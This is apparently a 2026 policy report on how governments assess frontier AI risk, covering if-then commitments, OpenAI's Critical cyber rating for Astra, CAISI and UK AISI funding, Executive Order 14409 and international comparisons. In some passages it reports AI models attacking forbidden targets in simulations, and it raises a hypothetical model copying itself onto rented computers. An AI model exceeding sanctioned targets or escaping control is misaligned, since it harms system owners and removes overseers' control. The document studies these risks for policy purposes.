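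Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates of AI risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. General defences are the obvious candidates. Suppose ordinary criminals are expected to cause losses of 60 by attacking hospital networks, and better security would prevent a tenth of those losses at a cost of 5. The security would save 6, so it would pay for itself even if the probability of an AI attack were zero. Better detection of outbreaks would help against both natural and engineered diseases, and officials can fund it without settling how much AI helps a novice engineer one.

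Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied beneath their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is low, but asked that they also help if it is high. This seems right, because some defences would be too slow against a sudden advance in capability, and better hospital security would do little about a permanent loss of control.

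Winter and Bullock propose *radical optionality*, which means that governments build the capacity to regulate well but avoid heavy regulation until they need it. They argue mainly that recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. They recommend reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protections, government testing and better security at AI companies. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. They estimate that a US reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

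Officials with new tools may be tempted to use them too soon, or against political opponents. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason. They argue that the ability to test a model well protects citizens much more than it threatens them, and that elected politicians should supervise the officials who do the testing.

They are less persuasive about money. They think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount, because even a 5% chance that a policy helps would justify its cost. That is true only if the help would be very valuable, and it is little use for deciding which policy to fund first. The same reasoning would support almost unlimited spending on pandemics. But their basic claim doesn't depend on this argument about spending. In the earlier example, a delay that halved what the measure could avert cut the value of the test from 2.2 to 0.7.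 A government that can respond quickly loses less of that value, whatever the danger turns out to be.

A government that has the capacity to act still has to decide when to use it. Ministers who have kept every option open may keep postponing that decision, especially when a powerful industry wants them to delay.

### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability is found. People who disagree about when a capability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does. They also decide before anyone knows which company or product will be affected, so there is less room for bargaining afterwards.

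In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the tools needed to "pace" the automation of AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded in August with an if-then version of this idea. Governments and experts would identify which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, incentives would shift its computing power and staff towards safety research, public defences or wider use of existing AI. IFP leaves open the hardest questions, which are what exactly to measure and where to set the thresholds.

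IFP's suggested criteria for acting before a danger is proven fit the decision rule well. Policies should focus on serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and do some good even if the feared risk proves unlikely. They shouldn't put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

### "Cannot rule out" and GPT-6 Astra

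Most existing if-then commitments come from AI developers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra. The finding was preliminary, and OpenAI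 had not yet classified Astra as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring it for dangerous actions whenever it worked as an agent. OpenAI had taken a similar approach to biology in June 2025, when its models were nearing the High threshold.

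"Cannot rule out" reverses the usual burden of proof, because the safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the ability is absent. Suppose one commitment takes effect when the probability of a dangerous ability exceeds 50%, and another when it exceeds 5%. With the earlier prior of 20% and the test that catches 60% of dangerous models, a positive result triggers both commitments, and a negative result still triggers the second because the probability remains 9.5%. If the test caught 90% of dangerous models, a negative result would lower the probability to 2.6%, and the developer could proceed without the extra safeguards.

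The wording therefore affects how hard a developer tries to find the ability. A developer with a weak test will rarely have to act if the commitment requires proof, but it has a reason to improve the test if it must rule the ability out. The drawback is that a developer with a weak test must then add safeguards to many harmless models. In the example, out of a thousand models, all 800 harmless ones would need safeguards under the weaker test, compared with 40 under the better one. A "cannot rule out" trigger is so best suited to safeguards that are fairly easy to apply. OpenAI's first response was mostly of this kind, since it tightened security and monitoring and carried on developing the model.

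By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI now classified Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level.

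OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release. It had also paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back a larger training run until 28 August. The commitment was not the only reason, because *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also cites the break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for the company's added urgency about safeguards.

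OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the classification. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said in August that he did not think reserving powerful models for a chosen few was a good strategy, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). The commitment evidently changed how OpenAI built and released Astra, but OpenAI also decided whether the safeguards were good enough.

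### Who checks the threshold, and who keeps the promise

Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, praised OpenAI for disclosing facts about Astra that were against its interest. But it objected that OpenAI devised the scale, set the Critical threshold on it, and assesses whether a model has reached that threshold.

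OpenAI had promised to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing Astra, and outside results complicated its account. In September, before UK AISI's Zero Energy results, Irregular found that Astra had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Critical rating, because a model can qualify by finding flaws in individual products without completing an attack on a whole network.

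The evidence about Astra's behaviour is harder to reconcile. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the most likely to respect its instructions and limits. In simulations based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Later in September, UK AISI reported that in its own simulation, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be correct because the tests differed, but a government that had seen only OpenAI's figures would have been much too reassured.

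Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They want states to have the power to make the thresholds consistent, check them and enforce the promises attached to them.

A developer can also change its promise. Anthropic used to commit to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Mengesha and colleagues, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking verifiable measures too. Anthropic could therefore find a dangerous capability and still have no duty to slow down.

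A serious argument for the change is that one company's pause may avert very little harm if its competitors don't stop too. In the first example, the pause averted half of the loss and the threshold was 20%. If it averted only a tenth because rivals carried on, the threshold would be 5 ÷ 5, or 100%, and the pause would never be worth more than it cost. But each company can use this argument to justify waiting for the others. A government that can bind all the main developers at once would make the same pause far more effective, although it would still have to deal with developers abroad.

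### Planning by response capability

Developers' commitments specify what a company will do when a model crosses a threshold, but mostly not what the state will do. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting from the state's response. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Without knowing how likely this is, officials can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers that agency would need to have the machines shut down. If the same answers are useful in many scenarios, the government can prepare without deciding which one to expect.

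The idea comes from defence and disaster planning. The US government once derived a list of emergency capabilities from 15 national scenarios, but 12 of them involved terrorism, so the list leaned heavily towards that threat. To avoid this bias, Mengesha and colleagues chose scenarios that differ as much as possible across four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind, they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm or whether a human approves the crucial action, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination, which gave them 28 scenarios.

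They then listed 65 government capabilities. Each combines an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. For each capability in each scenario, a rater decides whether the capability would apply, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores, from 1 to 3, how effective the capability would be and how much it might harm others.

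A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The pilot compared five:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it … |
|---|---|
| No regret | helps without serious side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis without serious side effects |
| Do no harm | helps and costs the state only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | helps and has no realistic substitute |
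| Worst case | helps and has no realistic substitute in a scenario that threatens human existence |

Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this holds up, a government could start preparing before it has agreed on how likely the risks are or how much risk it will tolerate. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing a model's deployment came first, counting in about nine of the 28 scenarios (32%), while mobilising institutions counted in only about one (4%).

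These results are very weak evidence about what a government should buy. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. The 52 unrated capabilities could easily include some that belong at the top. When one scenario makes up almost 4% of a score, changing one judgement can also move a capability up or down the list. The team describes the ranking as tentative and the numbers as illustrative.

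The agreement between the rules is also less impressive than it sounds, because the rules overlap. All five require a capability to be at least somewhat effective. Anything that passes the decisive-only or do-no-harm rule in a scenario also passes the no-regret rule, and anything that passes the worst-case rule is also load-bearing. The rankings would therefore tend to be similar even if the ratings were poor. The rule that produced a different ranking concerns a choice ministers would face between broad coordination, which helps a little in many crises, and a power to contain a model, which matters a great deal in a few.

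The ratings also suggest that all but one of the 13 capabilities generally need preparation before a crisis, and that some loss-of-control scenarios would require 12 of them at once. These findings have the same weaknesses as the ranking, but the two cheapest recommendations hardly depend on the scores. Governments should decide now which institution would lead in each kind of crisis, and check that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Had Australia done both before September 2026, OpenAI's warning about Medicare might have gone straight to someone responsible for acting on it.

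## What the assessing bodies have: staff, money, access and authority

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold, partly because few governments could check. A government that wants to check needs specialists, secure computers, early access to models and staff with security clearances. It also needs legal powers in case a company refuses to cooperate, and a way to get an urgent finding to the people who can act on it. No major government has all of these in one place.

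### What the work requires

Expertise is probably the hardest of these to get. According to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), most federal employees could earn at most $195,200 in 2025, or $250,600 with every award and bonus, while the median software engineer at AI companies earned more than $500,000. Recruits from the industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies. Special rules let agencies hire AI specialists without the usual ranking and paperwork, but Mahmood thinks attracting good candidates is harder than selecting them.

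In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a much larger version of CAISI, with 80 to 150 technical staff. Their salaries alone would cost $20 million to $38 million a year if all earned the federal maximum, and at least $40 million to $75 million if all earned the industry median.

Testing takes far less computing than training. The Federation cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, whereas one company has built a cluster of 200,000 for training. The difficulty is keeping the chips secure. Some tests require evaluators to hold a copy of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could use to run the model. The Federation therefore recommends a core facility with no connection to outside networks, strong enough to withstand attacks by hostile states. Such a facility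 takes a long time to build, and without it the centre could not host weights safely, which would severely limit what it could test.

Some tests use government secrets, such as details of nuclear weapons design, so the people who run them need security clearances. A company cannot easily do this work alone, and a university usually can't either.

The Federation was more cautious about legal powers, asking the White House to study whether the government needs the right to demand access to models, collect incident reports and issue subpoenas, as transport accident investigators can. It went further on access to decision-makers, proposing that the centre's director become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, able to put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. In Australia, by comparison, OpenAI's warning about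 Medicare took nine days to get from an agency's inbox to the prime minister's office.

The Federation estimated that all this would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. These are rough figures from a policy proposal, but they give a scale for judging what governments spend.

### CAISI's budget and Britain's

CAISI gets much less money than UK AISI, although two news reports from 2026 seem to disagree about the size of its budget. In July, Transformer reported that CAISI had about $15 million for the year and UK AISI had almost six times as much. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget.

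The Associated Press and Transformer count different sources of CAISI's funding. According to a letter from members of the House of Representatives, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Congress gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $55 million for AI research and measurement and allocated $10 million of it to CAISI. The Associated Press counts only that $10 million. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government technology, because CAISI is spending the award over two years. The award dates from July 2024, when the centre still had its old name (GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund Announces Investments in Nuclear Safety and AI Governance* (2024)).

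The two reports imply similar British budgets. One report's figures give $80 million (eight times $10 million), and the other's give a little under $90 million (a little under six times $15 million).

The official figure for CAISI is $11.0 million, from NIST's June presentation *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). This is probably the best measure of its regular funding, and by that measure UK AISI has seven or eight times as much. The $15 million fairly describes what CAISI could spend in 2026, but the award from the fund will run out. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, so its funding per staff member is roughly twice CAISI's.

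CAISI's regular funding has hardly grown since it opened. Congress already gave it up to $10 million in the 2024 financial year, and two members' request for another $10 million failed, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Over the same period, frontier models went from failing expert-level hacking challenges to breaking into hardened networks.

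CAISI's $11.0 million budget would pay 44 people at the maximum federal salary, with nothing left for computers or laboratories. The biology trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, so running two a year, as METR suggests, would take about a third of the budget. Running a model through a simulated attack costs little by comparison, but building a simulation like Zero Energy takes months of staff time.

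The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding to $28.0 million in the 2027 financial year, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes overall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The $28.0 million is less than half of the Federation's lowest estimate, and it might not all be spent on judging dangers, since its stated purpose is to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and help the United States dominate foreign competitors. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including promoting the adoption of AI, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of the five was finding out whether an American model could cause a catastrophe, although CAISI does test for this.

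### Executive Order 14409

President Trump decided that the government should examine the most capable models before release, and he gave the main role to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems. He did this in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026.

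Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST has only an advisory role. The agencies must consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director.

The order leaves the determination to the NSA's director, after consultation with the White House and other agencies. Commentators generally take this to mean that the director decides which models are covered. It could also mean that the director sets the threshold, since the preceding sentence in the order is about determining the threshold, and the order doesn't separately name who applies it to a particular model. On either reading, the director has the decisive role.

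Developers can then choose how far to cooperate. They may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The aim is for operators of power grids, hospitals and banks to use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get a similar one. The order expressly does not authorise a licence or any other compulsory approval before release.

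The 30 days in the order come before the release to trusted partners, which could be well before the public release. Reports often describe them as coming before the public release, as Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* does. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that offered access for three days would comply.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said a 30-day period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

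Thirty days is long enough to run automated hacking tests if they already exist, but too short for a trial with volunteers like the eight-week one in biology. The order covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for early access. The government runs other classified tests. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, and the national laboratories have tested in a top-secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

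The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if a major developer declines to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. The order also brought no new money. The Treasury, for instance, must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws that AI finds, but had not specifically requested funds for it in its 2027 budget.

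### Secret tests and who can check them

Keeping thresholds and test problems secret has advantages. Foreign governments could use a published threshold to learn what the NSA considers a dangerous hacking ability, and so infer something about American attack methods and defences. Published test problems can also end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI feared with Astra. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train or present a model so that it scored just below it.

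An error in a secret test is much harder to find. Readers of UK AISI's Zero Energy results could allow for the misconfigured router because the institute disclosed it. If the same thing happened in a classified test, the public would never know, and the developer might not either, because the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that a company can decline to take part but cannot refuse the label or contest the test behind it.

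In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raised a related objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the director's formal role, since three agencies develop the tests together. But all three belong to the government that makes the final decision, so the central objection holds. There are also no published criteria for becoming a "trusted partner", although these partners get early access to some of the most powerful hacking tools.

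The Federation's remedy is to use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The centres have security-cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

Such assessors would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government. The Federation's candidates already work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch technical mistakes, but they would be less likely to object if officials chose a threshold for political reasons. Publishing how often the tests miss a dangerous model or give a false alarm would help guard against this, and it need not reveal the test questions.

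The nuclear tests suggest that secret work can still produce results that can be shared. Anthropic and the government used their findings to develop a classifier that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

### CAISI stops publishing

In June, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while they put the executive order into effect. The order allowed 60 days, until 1 August, for the tests and the voluntary framework. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still was not publishing, although its joint finding with UK AISI on the Chinese model Kimi K3 had become public in July.

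Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected early. On 30 June he wrote to two White House officials, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios, asking them to allow publication "to the extent possible" (letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role but wanted it to work alongside CAISI. He argued mainly that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid them, and that open findings help other researchers build better tests.

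His argument is strongest for Chinese open-weight models. Anyone can download and test them, so keeping CAISI's results secret protects little. His argument is weaker for an unreleased American model with a new way of attacking real systems, which a blanket halt treats the same way, because even a careful summary might help an attacker.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over, and his connection with Anthropic seems to have been one reason. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also been CAISI's acting director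 since July.

CAISI's chain of command has also become unclear. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April, according to a report by The Information that CNA summarised in October. The Information also reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Nobody has publicly confirmed how the arrangement works.

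Some people think it could help, since staff close to the president's advisers are more likely to be heard and perhaps to get a bigger budget. The Federation's own proposal called for a direct line to the president. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Both could be right, and the halt in publishing CAISI's results makes the critics' fear harder to dismiss. With the results secret and the reporting line informal, outsiders can't tell when the White House ignores or misdescribes a finding.

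Moving staff between government bodies also does not create expertise. If three senior officials leave a small testing centre to advise the White House, the centre loses leaders. The House Science Committee's *Kratsios Budget Hearing Charter* (2026) puts the budget of Kratsios's whole office at $8.0 million for the 2026 financial year, which is less than CAISI's.

### The Super Intelligence Force

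On 4 October Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. It reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

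The force therefore has the access to decision-makers that CAISI lacks, but none of its four named leaders runs a body that tests frontier models. The personnel chief, Scott Kupor, could still help CAISI, because his office controls many of the hiring and pay rules that Mahmood describes. For example, it can allow salaries above the usual maximum for some AI posts.

The force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The deadline is 1 February 2027, counting from 4 October. Trump has also commissioned a separate report on risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs. Neither report seems to have appeared by early December.

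Clayton said in October that one of his priorities was to create a process for companies to report incidents, and that the task force was considering making reports mandatory. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that his example was a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. Mandatory reporting would be a change for an administration that has relied on voluntary promises.

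For now it still relies on them. Six companies signed a White House accord in September, and on 3 December the task force met them to agree on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and by 31 January 2027 a committee of independent board members is to review compliance (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The auditors may do good work, but the companies choose and pay them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press report what role would be left for government testing if companies set up or hired their own evaluators. One answer is that government testers can use secrets that no private auditor may see, and that a company cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome result, though it can refuse to let them in.

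### Bills to put CAISI in statute

No law sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so a president could change or abolish them without asking Congress, and developers have no duty to listen to the centre. People with quite different politics want to fix this. In a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Mahmood argues that a statute would protect CAISI from a future administration redirecting it.

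Transformer describes two attempts. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's current work into law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more powers. A House committee considered the bill in late June. Supporters wanted to authorise much more money, but a House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill therefore authorises $20 million, which is $8 million less than the administration requested.

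The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft in July, would go further. It would authorise $100 million, an amount within the Federation's range, and move CAISI out of NIST to another part of the Commerce Department. The centre would license independent organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft's provision overriding state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats, which left the bill almost no chance of passing in that Congress. Even if it had passed, Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate bill, because an authorisation only permits spending.

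Some legislators have talked about moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, Defense or State Department. They reason that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with warning about a profitable product. The Energy Department already has classified laboratories and supercomputers. But a move would take time and might drive away some of the staff, who are CAISI's main asset.

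The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects somewhat. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours much stricter regulation, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the new Senate. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, which seems possible for a modest measure with Republican support. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favour, a bill would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin therefore suggests putting CAISI's funding into a bill the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

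More money alone would not give CAISI influence. Transformer reports that the centre's tests seem to have had little effect on the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models.

### Expertise and authority in five systems

The people who know how to test a frontier model are usually not the people who can decide what the government does about it, a problem the Asia Society calls the *expertise-authority gap*. In Washington, CAISI has the most experience with frontier models. The NSA, the Treasury, the national cyber director and the president's staff have far more power, but their specialists mostly work on networks, finance or foreign threats. No agency is clearly responsible for deciding when a model's abilities should lead the government to step in.

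The table compares the American system with four others. It gives budgets only for CAISI and UK AISI, which the 2026 news reports compare.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | CAISI: $11.0m a year (June 2026) | UK AISI: about $80–90m a year and over three times CAISI's staff (2026) | AI Office with a lead scientific adviser; can appoint outside experts (2026) | Spread over ministries and research institutes (mid-2026) | An AI Safety Institute, in place by September 2026 |
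| Secure testing | Top-secret nuclear tests since April 2024; classified hacking tests ordered in June 2026 | Rebuilt test environment announced on 1 October 2026 | Setting up secure environments (September 2026) | No known equivalent of CAISI's links with security agencies (mid-2026) | Government guidance on securing AI tests |
| Access before release | Voluntary; up to 30 days for covered models (June 2026) | Voluntary; covers the latest generation, according to the AI minister (October 2026) | Can request access for a formal evaluation (since 2 August 2026) | Security assessments when services register | Mainly what companies and other governments choose to share |
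| Power over a model | None for CAISI | None for UK AISI | Can request safeguards, restriction or recall (since 2 August 2026) | The internet regulator can withhold registration | Considering mandatory incident reports (late 2026) |
| Route to decision-makers | Informal reporting to the White House (November 2026) | Chief technology officer also advises the prime minister (July 2026) | Part of the Commission, which takes the decisions | Internet regulator answers to a senior party commission | Medicare warning took nine days to arrive (September 2026) |

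Unlike the United States and Britain, China requires companies to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, and requires those that build large language models to go through security assessments. But this regulator developed to oversee online content, algorithms and data. Other ministries handle industry, research, policing and intelligence, and none of them specialises in the risks of frontier models.

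Chinese expertise lies mostly in research institutes. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a group that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. The body that foreigners most often compare with CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutes that does not test models itself, though several members do. Official standards bodies issued a national safety framework in September 2025 that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and grades risks by severity. It remains unclear who in Beijing would decide that a particular model had reached a dangerous grade.

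Britain has given UK AISI no powers, but has linked it closely to parts of government that have them. Jade Leung is both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, so worrying results can reach the prime minister quickly. In September 2025 a former AI chief of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. UK AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and supplies evidence to regulators with legal powers.

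Developers appear to value UK AISI's work too. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable mention several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is fairly weak evidence that CAISI's testing is worse, because developers choose which outside findings to print, and CAISI may have reported problems privately when it could not publish. But the documentation suggests that well-funded evaluators can make a difference without the power to compel anyone.

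British influence is limited, however, because it depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and on personal connections that a new prime minister could end. If a developer refused to fix a dangerous flaw in a model, UK AISI could warn ministers and the public but could not stop the model's release.

The EU has the opposite problem. On paper, the Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models than any other Western authority, but it needs people who can use them. When a company replies to a request for information, someone has to understand the technical claims, notice what the company has left out and write the next question. A formal evaluation would be even more demanding.

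Outside experts should help, but AI companies and other governments want to hire many of the same people. The Commission had apparently not begun a formal evaluation by early December, perhaps partly because it was short of staff and partly because it was cautious about the disputed legal questions. Until the AI Office can run demanding tests itself, the company's own account of a model will carry too much weight.

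### Sharing results between governments

No state can test everything, so governments have good reason to share the work. Sharing saves money, and it can expose mistakes, because two teams rarely set up a test in exactly the same way. CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum of understanding on joint research and testing, which has produced evaluations of American and Chinese models.

The American changes of 2026 make sharing results harder. An ally with the right clearances might see the NSA's results, but most governments would not, and they have also lost most of CAISI's public reports. The White House reportedly asked to keep new models from British testers, which shows that even UK AISI, the best-funded institute, can lose access. Australia relies heavily on results from Washington and London, so it could lose information when CAISI stops publishing, and more if UK AISI has nothing new to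 test.

Smaller governments can still test open-weight models themselves as soon as they come out, and work out what foreign results mean at home. For example, UK AISI's hardened network had no neglected old systems, and only Australian officials can find out how many of those their own hospitals and agencies have. A few people who understand evaluations and know the country's networks can do this work without an institute the size of Britain's.

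Cooperation between the United States and China is much less developed. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but sent diplomats and security officials instead of people who test models. The talks did not continue after the change of president in Washington. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks at their May 2026 summit, and Beijing announced the agreement as a formal result.

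The Asia Society expects the same gap to slow these talks. An American evaluator from CAISI could not commit the United States to a threshold, and a Chinese diplomat could not say how a Chinese model performed on a test. Access is another problem. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a model's safety without access to it, but officials in Washington easily see requests for access as attempts to obtain American technology.

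The Asia Society thinks the United States and China may find it easier to start with weapons misuse, especially biological and nuclear, than with hacking, because neither government wants such abilities to spread to other groups. Each could describe how it tests for these abilities without handing over a model. Hacking is more sensitive because the United States accuses China of attacking American infrastructure and would be reluctant to explain which attacks its own tests can detect.

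## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026, US officials decided in about a day that a newly released AI model was too dangerous to leave in public use. They made Anthropic withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad, to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Anthropic restored access about 18 days later.

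The government never published the order, so outsiders have had to rely on leaked letters, Anthropic's statements, a few public remarks by officials, and many unnamed sources.

### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes it as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers and other safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for companies that use its models to defend their systems.

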